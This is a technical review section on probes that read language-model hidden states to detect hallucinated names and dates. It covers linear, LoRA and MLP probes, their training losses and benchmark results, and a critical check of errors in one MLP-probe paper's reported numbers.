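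−ln 0.1 − ln 0.1 − ln 0.9 ≈ 2.30 + 2.30 + 0.11 = 4.71

Nearly all of this loss comes from "born" and "in". The probe could reduce it by scoring these words higher, but then it would tend to flag them before correct years too.

The span-maximum loss uses only the highest score in the span, so here it is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11. A hallucinated span gets a low loss if any one token scores high, but a correct span gets a low loss only if every token scores low. If the year were right and the probe gave the same three scores, the loss would be −ln(1 − 0.9) ≈ 2.30.

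Obeso and colleagues combine the two losses:

L = (1 − ω) Σᵢ wᵢ·CE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ CE(yₛ, max pᵢ over the tokens i in s)

CE stands for cross-entropy. The first sum runs over all tokens i, and wᵢ is 10 inside an extracted span and 1 elsewhere. The second sum runs over the spans s.

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. Starting with the span-maximum loss alone would work badly, because it adjusts the score of only one token per span, and at first that token has the highest score largely by accident. The token-wise loss gives a rough signal for every token, and the span-maximum loss later concentrates it on the most informative one.

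As a side effect, words outside the spans drop out of the loss once ω reaches 1. The main tests ignore these words too, since they take the highest score inside each extracted entity and measure how well these scores separate hallucinated entities from supported ones. In live use, nobody has marked the entities in advance, so a high score on an ordinary word is a false alarm. The first part of training discourages such scores, but the AUROC doesn't show how well this works. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses one probe to locate each entity and another to judge whether it is hallucinated.

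### Results on long and short answers

The linear probe reads the hidden state about 95% of the way through the model, at layer 30 of 32 for Llama-3.1-8B and layer 76 of 80 for Llama-3.3-70B. The LoRA probe has the same linear classifier but also makes small changes to the layers before it.

Obeso and colleagues tested both on four kinds of text. LongFact uses prompts from the same source as the training data. HealthBench has medical questions the probes had not seen. TriviaQA has short answers, and MATH has worked solutions to math problems. The table gives AUROC, with Llama-3.1-8B before the slash and Llama-3.3-70B after it.

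| Detector | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.76 / 0.71 | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.90 / 0.81 | 0.71 / 0.78 |
| Entropy | 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.67 / 0.65 | 0.94 / 0.84 | 0.78 / 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.65 / 0.60 | 0.91 / 0.81 | 0.85 / 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.85 / 0.87 | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.95 | 0.85 / 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.88 / 0.88 |

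On long text, even the linear probes caught far more hallucinations than any uncertainty score. At a 10% false positive rate on LongFact, the linear probes caught 59% of the hallucinated entities for the smaller model and 65% for the larger one. The LoRA probes caught 68% and 72%, while none of the uncertainty scores caught more than 39%.

Probes for the other three models gave similar results, though they were trained on far less data, only 2,000 labelled answers each. On LongFact, the linear probes scored between 0.82 and 0.85 and the LoRA probes between 0.87 and 0.89. A developer with a similar open model could therefore train a usable probe with about $1,400 of labelling.

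Semantic entropy did poorly partly because it is hard to apply to long text. Obeso and colleagues cut each answer just before an entity, had the model continue it ten times, and computed the semantic entropy of the continuations. But a sentence that begins "Her other books include" has many correct continuations, so entropy can be high even when everything the model generates is correct. The score works much better on TriviaQA because a question such as "In what year did the bridge open?" has only one right answer.

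The task was also easier because the test included only TriviaQA questions that the model had answered correctly in all five attempts or wrongly in all five, leaving out those it sometimes got right.

The probes used about 25,000 labelled answers and the uncertainty scores used none, so a closer comparison is with a model that learns from such labels to judge its own text. Obeso and colleagues first asked each model whether a sentence it had written contained a hallucination. AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Fine-tuning the model on up to 10,000 labelled sentences improved this only slightly.

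Qin and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning, perhaps because they put each claim in its own prompt, whereas Obeso and colleagues asked about sentences in the middle of a conversation. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts or training data might have worked better.

HealthBench is a weaker test of transfer than a fully independent dataset would be. Its questions are new, but LongFact++ also has medical topics, and the same pipeline labelled both sets. The scores do show that the probes work on questions people ask about their health, as well as on prompts written to draw out as many details as possible.

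Precision would be lower for models that make fewer mistakes. OpenAI reports average hallucination rates of 0.8% to 9.6% on LongFact prompts for seven of its models, including GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking, without web browsing. If 1% of entities were wrong, a detector with 72% recall at 10% false positives would have a precision of about 7%.

### The result on mathematics

Neither probe was trained on mathematics, and MATH solutions contain few names or dates. Obeso and colleagues scored each solution by its highest token score and checked whether the final answer was correct. The linear probes reached 0.85 and 0.86. For the smaller model, semantic entropy did about equally well but needed ten extra solutions per problem.

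Obeso and colleagues conclude that the probes detect some broader sign of correctness. Solution length may also contribute to the result, because longer solutions have more chances to contain a high score, and hard problems tend to produce both longer solutions and more errors. If each token had a 0.1% chance of a high score for unrelated reasons, a 200-token solution would have an 18% chance of containing at least one, and an 800-token solution a 55% chance. However, length alone is unlikely to explain the result, because perplexity and entropy use the same maximum rule and scored only between 0.69 and 0.78. Comparing correct and incorrect solutions of similar length would give a better estimate of what the probes had learned.

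### Training on short answers does not replace long text

Trivia answers are easy to label because the reference answer is known, so Obeso and colleagues tested whether a linear probe trained on short answers would also work on long ones. They trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on only one kind of text, varied the number of training examples, and repeated each run three times.

Probes trained on long text did almost as well on TriviaQA as probes trained on TriviaQA itself, with a gap of less than 0.05 in AUROC. On long text, probes trained on TriviaQA scored about 0.10 below probes trained on long text. Training on more trivia questions improved the scores but did not close the gap.

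One likely reason is that each trivia answer contains a single labelled entity, so a probe can do well by recognising obscure questions. That doesn't help it separate the right names and dates in a long biography from the wrong ones. A probe trained on long text has to find a signal specific to each entity, which is useful in short answers too. CH-Wang and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry between a model's own errors and constructed ones on two of their three tasks.

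In this experiment, the model wrote both the short and the long answers, so the loss of 0.10 can't come from reading someone else's text. It must come from differences in answer length, the number of entities and the way errors arise. These differences would also affect a static probe, in addition to the change of author.

All the probes in this experiment were linear, and those trained on long text worked well on it, so a linear detector can be useful on free text. Obeso and colleagues compared linear probes with LoRA probes, which leaves open whether an MLP would do better on the same hidden states. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) later reused their labels to train MLP probes.

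### LoRA probes change the model

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds a small correction to some of a model's weight matrices. A matrix W becomes W + BA, where B has only a few columns and A has the same number of rows. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With 16 columns in B and 16 rows in A, A and B together contain about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Training adjusts A and B together with the linear probe and leaves W unchanged.

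The corrections alter the hidden states to make them easier for a linear probe to read, much like the trained input vectors in PEP. On LongFact, LoRA raised AUROC by 0.04 for both main models.

However, the model uses the same hidden states to choose its next word, so the corrections also change what it writes. Obeso and colleagues limit this by adding a penalty to the loss:

total loss = (1 − λ)·probe loss + λ·penalty

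They tried two penalties. The first is the ordinary language-modelling loss, which rewards the model for giving a high probability to the actual next token in a text. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the full set of next-token probabilities before and after the change. For one position in the text it is

KL = Σᵥ p(v) ln(p(v)/q(v))

where v runs over all possible next tokens, p is the changed model's probability and q is the original's. Suppose the original model chooses between two words with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the corrections change these to 0.87 and 0.13, the divergence is about 0.005. A change to 0.74 and 0.26 gives about 0.10.

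The effects on Llama-3.1-8B were large without a suitable penalty. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the changed model's answers to the original's, so 50% means no difference. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning.

| Probe | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU | AUROC on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (model unchanged) | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
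| LoRA, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, language-modelling penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, language-modelling penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.061 | 47.2% | 72.1% | 0.888 |
| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.051 | 32.5% | 67.6% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

The LoRA probes behind the headline results were trained with a weak language-modelling penalty and made the model's answers clearly worse. With the strong KL penalty, the probe kept about 90% of its advantage over the linear probe, and the model stayed close to the original. Obeso and colleagues recommend this version, and the results support that choice.

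The language-modelling penalty is less reliable because it rewards only the token that came next. The model can lower the penalty by fitting the training text more closely, even as its probabilities for other tokens drift from their original values. Raising λ from 0.01 to 0.5 therefore increased the divergence instead of reducing it.

The win rate of 52.8% shouldn't count as an improvement. With λ at 0.9999, the training objective consists almost entirely of staying close to the original model, so that setting's win rate should be very near 50%, but it was measured at 46.3% (90% interval 44.3% to 48.8%). Differences of three or four points can evidently arise without any real change in quality.

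Some LoRA probes also made the models more cautious. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B named the wrong referee for a match. With LoRA, it still gave a wrong answer but added that it could not confirm it. When a user asked for evidence on collagen and arthritis, Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA described several studies, then wrote in its reference list that it could not find them. Obeso and colleagues present these as anecdotes, and they saw the effect only when the probe read the last layer and the penalty was weak.

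The AUROC figures for LoRA probes come from text that the original model wrote. In live use, the LoRA-adapted model writes the text, so the probe scores answers that may differ from those in the test. A developer could avoid this by having the original model write the text and running the adapted copy over it, but then every token would need a second pass.

### Stopping an answer

Obeso and colleagues also used LoRA probes, trained under the strong KL penalty, to block doubtful answers to SimpleQA questions. If any token scored above 0.5, the system discarded the answer and abstained.

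Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B attempted 76.1% of the questions and was right on 27.9% of those. With the probe, it attempted 19.1% and was right on 50.4%. For 1,000 questions, that means about 212 right answers and 549 wrong ones without the probe, and about 96 right and 95 wrong with it.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the probe | 212 | 549 | 239 |
| With the probe | 96 | 95 | 809 |

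The number of wrong answers fell by 83%, but the system also lost 55% of its right answers. Across the five models, this loss ranged from 46% for Llama-3.1-8B to 71% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

Obeso and colleagues consider this impractical for users who expect accurate and helpful answers, but that depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The probe removed 454 wrong answers and 116 right ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. Under Artificial Analysis's scoring rule, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer, the net score would rise from −337 to +1. But the system would still decline four out of five questions, and half of its remaining answers would be wrong.

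On SimpleQA, the probe stopped 83% of the wrong answers but also 55% of the right ones. It was much less selective than on TriviaQA, where the LoRA probe for the same model caught 95% of wrong answers at a 10% false positive rate. The TriviaQA test included only questions the model consistently got right or consistently got wrong, and it scored only the tokens of the answer, whereas on SimpleQA a high score on any word was enough to stop the answer. Raising the threshold above 0.5 would keep more right answers but let more wrong ones through.

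Stopping at the first warning would not work for long text. Suppose an answer contains 30 correct names and dates, and the detector has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each one. If the false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. A system for long answers would have to highlight doubtful words or look them up, and leave the rest of the answer in place.

### Errors between real entities

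A sentence can be false even though every name in it is real. The labelling instructions cover some of these cases by requiring each entity to be correct in its context. If a model wrote that Marie Curie discovered radium together with Albert Einstein, a labeller could mark "Albert Einstein" as hallucinated. But if it wrote that Albert Einstein discovered radium together with Marie Curie, the wrong name would come first. The model has not yet mentioned radium when it writes "Albert Einstein", so a probe that scores each token as it appears has no basis for flagging the name. It can only flag the error later, on a word such as "radium" that would be correct in a sentence about someone else.

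Other errors can't be traced to a single name, and for these the labelling model sometimes marked a longer phrase, such as "never ratified by the U.S. Senate due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson". The senator is real, but the mistake might be the failure to ratify, the reason for it or the person responsible. The span-maximum loss allows the probe to flag any word in the phrase, so a reader can't tell from the flag what to correct. Obeso and colleagues estimate that such phrases are a minority, because nine out of ten spans were no longer than 13 tokens.

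The number of long spans doesn't show how often the labelling model overlooked a false relation, because the model was told to look for names, dates and other short items. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026) suggests that false relations are harder to catch in general. It tested how well language models detect hallucinations in several languages, and in each language they did best on wrong entities, worse on wrong relations and worst on errors that affected a whole sentence. These models read the text, so the result doesn't directly measure how well probes work. But training labels from a language model would probably also miss false relations more often than wrong entities.

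### The ceiling set by noisy labels

Obeso and colleagues warn that labelling errors limit how well any probe can score. Their second audit allows a rough estimate of that limit. Let m be the share of entities labelled as hallucinated that are actually correct. A perfect detector would rank every real hallucination above every correct entity, but it would have no reason to rank the mislabelled entities above other correct ones. Its measured AUROC would be

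(1 − m) × 1 + m × 0.5 = 1 − m/2

Suppose the labelling model extracts 1,000 entities, of which 200 are hallucinated. At the audit's error rates, it labels all 200 correctly and wrongly flags 15.8% of the other 800, or about 126. Then m, the share of flagged entities that are wrongly flagged, is 126/326, or 39%. A perfect detector would have an AUROC of 0.81 against these labels, which is lower than the 0.90 scored by the LoRA probe for Llama-3.3-70B.

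About 40% of the entities would have to be hallucinated for a perfect detector to reach 0.90 with the same labelling errors. That share is high, but possible for prompts designed to draw out obscure details. If the real share is lower, the probe may have scored above the ceiling because the labelling model makes fewer mistakes on ordinary model answers than it did in the audit. Alternatively, the labelling model's mistakes may follow a pattern that the probe has learned, so repeating them raises its score.

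The second explanation seems more likely, because Obeso and colleagues expect facts from Wikipedia to be easier to verify than the details in real answers. Obscure true facts would produce such a pattern, since the labelling model often can't confirm them on the web and the language model's hidden states may show that it recalls them only weakly. A probe that flagged every weakly recalled detail would agree with the labels even where the details were true.

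As a further check, Obeso and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 relabel 224 of the test answers. The probes' AUROC rose from 0.91 to 0.92 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.93 to 0.94 for Llama-3.3-70B, so the scores don't depend only on how Claude 4 Sonnet labels answers. But both labellers are models from the same company, and any labeller that relies on web search will have trouble confirming obscure facts.

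## MLP probes on single tokens

Obeso and colleagues left open whether an MLP probe would outperform a linear one on the same hidden states. The two kinds of probe had performed equally well when reading the last token of supplied answers. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, December 2025) reports that MLP probes outperform linear ones on single tokens in generated text. The claim that free text needs nonlinear probes depends heavily on this result, but the paper's numbers contain several errors, and only part of the result holds up when checked.

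### One hidden state, several layers

Liang and Wang attached their probes to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they describe as frozen, meaning that training doesn't change its weights. The MLP probe takes one token's hidden state at one layer, a list of 3,584 numbers, and reduces it to fewer numbers through several layers of its own. These layers use ReLU or GELU (a smoothed version of ReLU), with normalisation to keep the values in a similar range.

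The labels come from the dataset that Obeso and colleagues released. Qwen wrote the answers in two test sets, LongFact and LongFact-Augmented, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote those in the other two, HealthBench and TriviaQA. The paper names only Qwen when describing the probe comparison, but it also trains probes on Llama in its layer search, so it is unclear which model processed these answers. The MLP probe's largest gain is on TriviaQA, so that gain may be on text that a model other than the probed one wrote.

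### A loss with four parts

The training loss is

L = L_focal + λ₁·L_span + λ₂·L_sparse + λ₃·L_KL

where the three λs set how much each added part counts.

The focal part deals with the rarity of hallucinated tokens. For one token, let q be the probability that the probe gives to the correct label, so q = p for a hallucinated token and q = 1 − p for any other. The cross-entropy is −ln q. In its standard form, focal loss multiplies this by two factors:

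−a(1 − q)^γ ln q

The two labels can have different weights a, and γ is usually 2. When q is close to 1, the factor (1 − q)^γ is close to 0, so tokens that the probe already classifies well add little to the loss.

Suppose an answer contains 100 ordinary words that the probe scores at 0.05 and one invented date that it scores at 0.3. The words have a cross-entropy of 0.051 each, or 5.1 in total, and the date has 1.2, so the words make up about four fifths of the loss. With focal loss (γ = 2 and a = 1), the words contribute 0.013 in total and the date 0.59, so the probe learns almost entirely from the date. However, focal loss also gives extra weight to wrongly labelled tokens, such as the correct entities that the labelling pipeline sometimes flags, because they look like hard cases too.

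The span part of the loss is a softer version of the span-maximum loss. It scores each labelled span with a weighted average of its token scores, in which higher-scoring tokens count more. If the weights are a softmax of the scores themselves and three tokens score −2, −2 and 2 before the sigmoid, the third token gets 96% of the weight and the span scores 1.86, close to the maximum of 2. A plain average would give −0.67. Each training step adjusts the scores of all tokens in the span, not only the highest one as with the maximum.

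The sparsity part penalises probes that give high scores to many tokens. The KL part penalises changes in the language model's next-token probabilities, as in the LoRA probes of Obeso and colleagues.

To reduce noise, Liang and Wang also ignore the labels of any segment containing a token that the language model gave a very low probability. But a low probability can be a sign of guessing, so this rule may discard some of the hallucinations that are most useful for training.

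To measure what each part contributes, they removed the parts one at a time.

| Part removed | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Focal | −0.372 | −0.441 |
| Sparsity | −0.057 | −0.139 |
| KL | −0.023 | −0.055 |
| Span | −0.013 | −0.171 |

The detector almost stops working without the focal part of the loss. But this is also the only part that compares the scores of single tokens with their labels, so removing it doesn't show whether the focusing factor itself helps. Replacing it with weighted cross-entropy would test that.

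Removing the KL part lowered recall by 0.055, which is harder to explain. A frozen model gives the same next-token probabilities before and after training, so the KL part is always zero and can't affect the probe. For this reason, Obeso and colleagues use no such penalty for their linear probes.

The experiments may have used LoRA adapters, which the paper mentions when it introduces the KL part. It also reports that the language-modelling loss fell faster with the MLP probe than with the linear one, which is impossible if the model is frozen. With adapters, the two probes would have read different hidden states, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of the MLP. If there were no adapters, the change of 0.055 must be random variation between runs, and it is larger than the MLP probe's advantage on three of the four test sets.

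### Searching for a layer

By default, the probe reads the hidden state 95% of the way through the model. Liang and Wang also propose a search for a better layer, using Bayesian optimisation. They train probes at three random layers and measure recall at 10% false positives on validation data. A Gaussian process then predicts the recall at every other layer, along with an uncertainty that grows with distance from the layers already tried. The next layer to try is the one with the highest expected improvement,

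EI(l) = E[max(0, U(l) − U_best)]

where U(l) is the unknown result at layer l and U_best is the best result so far.

For example, suppose the best recall so far is 0.69. The process predicts 0.68 for one layer, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and 0.66 for another, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The expected improvements are 0.0008 and 0.0084. The search picks the second layer, despite its lower prediction, because it has a better chance of a large gain. After five such steps, the search has trained eight probes.

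The paper supports this method with a theorem, which states that the gap between the best layer tried and the best layer overall shrinks to zero as the number of trials grows. But the theorem is about a different rule, called GP-UCB, which picks the layer with the highest value of

μ(l) + √β·σ(l)

Here μ is the predicted result, σ its uncertainty and β a chosen constant. A proof for this rule doesn't automatically apply to expected improvement. Even a proof for the right rule would be of little use after eight trials in a model with 28 layers. Trying every layer is also practical, since one pass through the text produces the hidden states of all of them. CH-Wang and colleagues trained probes at 80 positions.

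The search selected layer 22 of 32 for Llama-3.1-8B and layer 29 for Qwen2.5-7B, which has only 28 layers. This may be because software often counts the token's vector before the first layer as an extra hidden state. For example, *Team eye-be-am at SHROOM-Visions* (Schwartz, 2026) lists 33 hidden states for a model with 32 layers. On that count, Qwen's 29th hidden state is the output of its last layer. Liang and Wang conclude that middle-to-high layers work best, which fits Llama but not Qwen, the model they used for their main comparison.

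### The reported gains

The table gives the published results for both probes, with every token scored separately.

| Test set | Probe | AUROC | Recall at 10% false positives | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Linear | 0.9022 | 0.6891 | 0.9022 | 0.8829 | 0.5280 |
| LongFact | MLP | 0.9528 | 0.7024 | 0.9528 | 0.8902 | 0.5715 |
| LongFact-Augmented | Linear | 0.8894 | 0.6103 | 0.8894 | 0.3043 | 0.5799 |
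| LongFact-Augmented | MLP | 0.9404 | 0.6395 | 0.9404 | 0.4828 | 0.0784 |
| HealthBench | Linear | 0.9648 | 0.7350 | 0.9648 | 0.3962 | 0.3798 |
| HealthBench | MLP | 0.9549 | 0.7695 | 0.9549 | 0.3231 | 0.4904 |
| TriviaQA | Linear | 0.8336 | 0.1730 | 0.8336 | 0.1178 | 0.3255 |
| TriviaQA | MLP | 0.9223 | 0.6891 | 0.9223 | 0.3886 | 0.4477 |

At a 10% false positive rate, the MLP probe caught more hallucinated tokens than a linear probe: 1 to 3 more out of every 100 on the long answers and 52 more out of every 100 on TriviaQA. Liang and Wang conclude that the MLP probe captures nonlinear patterns that a linear probe misses.

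Perplexity and entropy caught between 3% and 11% of the hallucinated tokens, which is no better than flagging tokens at random. In tests by Obeso and colleagues, perplexity caught 75% of the wrong answers that the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave on TriviaQA. Much of the difference probably comes from whether entities or single tokens are scored. A model that invents a person may be unsure of the first name but confident about how the surname continues. If an entity gets the highest score among its tokens, the uncertain first token is enough to catch it, whereas scoring every token separately counts the confident ones as misses.

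### Checking the numbers

The AUROC and accuracy columns are identical to four decimal places in all eight rows. The two measures are calculated differently, so this can't be a coincidence.

The other columns help to show which of the two measures was copied. Let π be the share of tokens that are hallucinated, A the accuracy, P the precision and R the recall. The probe misses π(1 − R) of all tokens. Each correct flag comes with 1/P − 1 false ones on average, so the false alarms make up πR(1/P − 1) of all tokens. The two kinds of error add up to 1 − A, which gives

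π = (1 − A) / (1 − R + R(1/P − 1))

For HealthBench, this is 0.0352/1.199 = 2.9% for the linear probe and 0.0451/1.537 = 2.9% for the MLP probe. The two results would be unlikely to agree if the numbers were not accuracies, so the AUROC column is probably a copy of the accuracy column. A detector that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 97.1% on HealthBench, higher than either probe's.

For LongFact, the same formula gives 18% hallucinated tokens for the linear probe and 9.5% for the MLP probe. Both probes are supposed to have been tested on the same set, so at least one number in these two rows is wrong. If the share was 9.5% for both, the linear probe's accuracy would be 94.9%, compared with 95.3% for the MLP probe. If it was 18% for both, the accuracies would be 90.2% and 91.0%. Either way, the MLP probe's reported advantage of five percentage points shrinks to less than one. The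 shares agree better for the remaining sets, at 6.3% and 5.9% for LongFact-Augmented and 5.3% and 6.2% for TriviaQA.

The precision and recall columns compare the probes at very different thresholds, so they don't show which probe is better. On LongFact-Augmented, the linear probe caught 58% of the hallucinated tokens and flagged about 9% of the correct ones, while the MLP probe caught 8% and flagged 0.5%. Liang and Wang also report a precision gain of more than 270% on TriviaQA, but the increase from 0.1178 to 0.3886 is 230%.

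That leaves recall at 10% false positives as the only usable comparison, but the same value, 0.6891, appears there for both the linear probe on LongFact and the MLP probe on TriviaQA. Seven of the eight recall values lie between 0.61 and 0.77, and the chance that some two of them would match to four decimal places by coincidence is about 1%. A copying error is a real possibility, and it would affect the paper's most striking result.

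The other columns limit how wrong that result could be. At its published threshold, the MLP probe caught 45% of the hallucinated tokens on TriviaQA while flagging 4% to 5% of the correct ones, so its recall at 10% false positives must be at least 45%. The linear probe caught 33% while flagging at least 13% of the correct tokens, so its recall at 10% false positives must be no higher than 33%. If these columns are right, the MLP probe beat the linear probe on TriviaQA by at least 12 percentage points, even if 0.6891 is a mistake.

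It is unclear why the linear probe did so badly there. Obeso and colleagues found that linear probes trained on long answers transferred well to TriviaQA, though they ran those probes on text written by the probes' own model. Liang and Wang's linear probe may have done badly because of how it was trained. They designed the four-part loss for the MLP probe, and they don't state in the main text whether they used the same loss for the linear probe or tuned it as carefully. They report that the two probes ended with similar losses on the labels, which suggests that both fitted the training data about equally well.

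When every token is scored separately, an MLP probe could also gain recall just by getting better at telling details such as names from ordinary words, without getting any better at telling correct details from invented ones. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, of which 50 belong to invented details, 200 to correct details and 750 to ordinary words. A false positive rate of 10% allows 95 false alarms. A probe that never flags ordinary words can therefore wrongly flag 95 of the 200 correct tokens, nearly half, and stay within that rate. Token scores also can't be compared with earlier scores for whole entities, such as the recall of 0.54 for the linear probe of Obeso and colleagues and 0.66 for their LoRA probe, both for Qwen on LongFact.

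On long text, the MLP probe's gains are small and could be random variation or an effect of the scoring. The gain on TriviaQA is probably real, but it may only show that one linear probe transferred unusually badly.

### Other detectors with an MLP

Several other groups have trained MLPs to find hallucinated tokens or answers. *NLP_CIMAT at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Stack-Sánchez, Alvarez-Carmona and López-Monroy, 2025) describes an entry in a competition to mark the hallucinated characters in text that language models wrote in 14 languages. The team ran each text through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained MLPs on each token's hidden state.

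The competition measured overlap, the number of characters that both the detector and the annotators marked divided by the number that either marked. If the annotators marked 20 characters and the detector 30, with 10 in common, the overlap is 10/40, or 0.25. In all 11 languages reported, the MLPs' published overlap was lower than that of a rule that marks every character. In English, the MLPs scored 0.17 and the rule scored 0.35. Farsi may be an exception, because its two scores look as if they were swapped. The correlation between the MLPs' scores and the annotations, which needs no threshold, was also below 0.15 in every language except Farsi, so a badly chosen threshold can't be the whole explanation for the low overlap. GPT-4o reached an overlap of 0.43 in English when asked to highlight the errors without any search, but Stack-Sánchez and colleagues point out that it is a much stronger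 model than the one behind the MLPs.

They also tried an MLP with three intermediate layers instead of two. The extra layer raised the average overlap from 0.190 to 0.201 when the MLP's input came from Llama's last layer, but lowered it slightly when the input came from layer 16 or 20. These results give little reason to expect a deeper MLP to help much.

Schwartz trained an MLP for a 2026 competition to detect hallucinations in text that describes images. A hallucination was anything in the text that the image does not support. A vision-language model with 4 billion parameters read text that another model had written. For each token, the MLP received two of the vision-language model's hidden states, one from that token and one from the token before it.

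The competition's main scores measure how well a detector's character scores correlate with the annotations. On the validation data, a detector that flags nothing would get about 0.29, since it earns full marks for texts without hallucinations. With the vision-language model frozen, the MLP scored 0.33 when the current token's state came from before the first layer and 0.37 when it came from layer 16 of 32. Layers 13 to 31 all gave between 0.36 and 0.37, so an elaborate search for the best one would have gained very little. (The previous token's state always came from the same layer in this test, which may have reduced the differences.)

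Including the previous token's hidden state showed almost no benefit. Replacing it with a second copy of the current token's state lowered the score by at most 0.008. Shuffling the previous states among the tokens lowered it by 0.049, and Schwartz takes both results as confirmation that the previous token is useful. But shuffling feeds the MLP misleading information, so the copy is the better test. Every configuration had only one training run. Training LoRA adapters together with the MLP helped far more, raising the score to 0.45.

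The third project, *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), worked with whole answers. Llama-2-7B answered questions about supplied passages, some of which did not contain the answer. Another language model judged whether the passage supported each answer, so the labels concern grounding. The simplest MLP, which took the average of the hidden states over all layers and tokens, had an AUROC of 0.744 on 5,000 new answers. A version that averaged over tokens but kept the layers separate reached 0.807, and a probe that used attention across tokens and layers reached 0.858.

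The simplest MLP had scored 0.953 on the data used for training and development, so it had memorised a lot that didn't carry over to new data. It may also have used answer length. Salehmohamed and colleagues padded short answers to 96 tokens with zeros, and their formula includes these zeros in the average, so the average for a 24-token answer is only a quarter as large as it would be without them. A linear probe on the same average would have shown how much of the 0.744 depended on using an MLP. None of these three projects reports a linear probe, so their results don't show whether single tokens need a nonlinear probe.

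### The model's own MLP layers

Each layer of a language model also has its own MLP, the feed-forward step, and some detectors read the values inside it. These built-in MLPs are easy to confuse with MLP probes, which are separate networks that researchers train and attach to the model.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*, developed a detector of this kind called TruthV. In recent models, the feed-forward step adds the vector

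m = Σᵢ kᵢvᵢ, where kᵢ = f(gᵢ·h)(uᵢ·h)

to the hidden state. The model learned the vectors gᵢ, uᵢ and vᵢ during its original training, and f is a fixed function similar to ReLU. Each number kᵢ determines how much of the "value vector" vᵢ the layer adds. TruthV looks for value vectors whose kᵢ at the last token tends to be highest for the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, or lowest.

TruthV needs 30 labelled examples and trains no weights. It ranks all value vectors by how often each picks the right answer, keeps the top 0.1% and uses their votes to answer new questions. With Gemma-2-2B, its accuracy averaged 70.3% across ten multiple-choice datasets, against 61.7% for an earlier method that compares the outputs of attention heads.

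TruthV needs alternative answers to compare. Liu and colleagues examined the best value vector on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two answers per question. The true answer usually had a higher kᵢ than the false answer to the same question. But both values shifted up or down from question to question, so the values for true and false answers overlapped heavily and no single threshold could separate them.

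A model writing free text produces one continuation, so there is no second answer to compare. For HaluEval, Liu and colleagues instead added "Yes" (correct) or "No" (hallucinated) after a response and compared the values for the two labels. With Qwen3-4B, this gave an average accuracy of 81%. Another model had invented most of the hallucinations in HaluEval on request. The method also judges a finished response, so to check every name and date in a long answer, a system would have to add both labels after each one and process them separately from the main text.

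Whether a detector is linear or nonlinear also depends on which activations it reads. Each kᵢ is a product of two functions of h, which makes it nonlinear in h, so a linear probe on the values kᵢ could draw a boundary that is curved in terms of h. The layer then adds m to the hidden state, so a linear probe at a later layer already has access to many nonlinear combinations of what earlier layers contained. This may be one reason why MLP probes so often fail to beat linear ones.

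### When a curved boundary would help

An MLP probe has the most to gain if different kinds of detail carry their signals in different directions. Imagine that invented names differ from real ones by two standard deviations along one direction, and that invented dates differ from real ones by the same amount along another direction at right angles to it. A probe that used the right direction for each kind would have an AUROC of 0.92. A single linear probe has to add the two directions together, which also adds their noise, and gets only 0.84. With k kinds of detail and normally distributed noise, the AUROC of the linear probe is

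Φ(2/√(2k))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For four kinds it is 0.76.

An MLP probe could recover most of this loss by first detecting whether the token belongs to a name, a date or a citation, and then applying the direction for that type. Lee and colleagues found that the mean-shift direction differs between datasets, which makes it plausible that it also differs between these types. But the directions for names and dates within one answer may be much more alike than those for different datasets. Obeso and colleagues' single linear probes worked reasonably well on answers that mixed names, dates and citations.

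The context could matter similarly. If the question only shifts the signal up or down, as Liu and colleagues found on PIQA, a linear probe can subtract the shift, as long as the hidden state represents it along some direction. An MLP probe is more useful if the context reverses the signal or changes its strength, as in the made-up example of biographies and court cases.

### A fair comparison

A better experiment could use the labels that Obeso and colleagues released. Researchers would run the answers once through the frozen model that wrote them, store the hidden states, and train a linear probe and an MLP on the same vectors with the same loss. For each probe, they would try the same number of combinations of layer, learning rate and penalty on large weights. Otherwise, the MLP might do better only because the linear probe was poorly tuned. In the paired-answer experiments, the linear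 probe matched the MLP only when it had a penalty on large weights. All questions on the same topic should also stay together in either the training or the test data, because LongFact++ has many questions on each topic and an MLP can memorise topics more easily than a linear probe.

The main metric should evaluate whole entities, using the highest token score within each one and counting false positives only among correct entities. False alarms on ordinary words also matter in practice, but they need a separate metric. Otherwise, a probe's accuracy on words like "the" could hide its poor accuracy on names.

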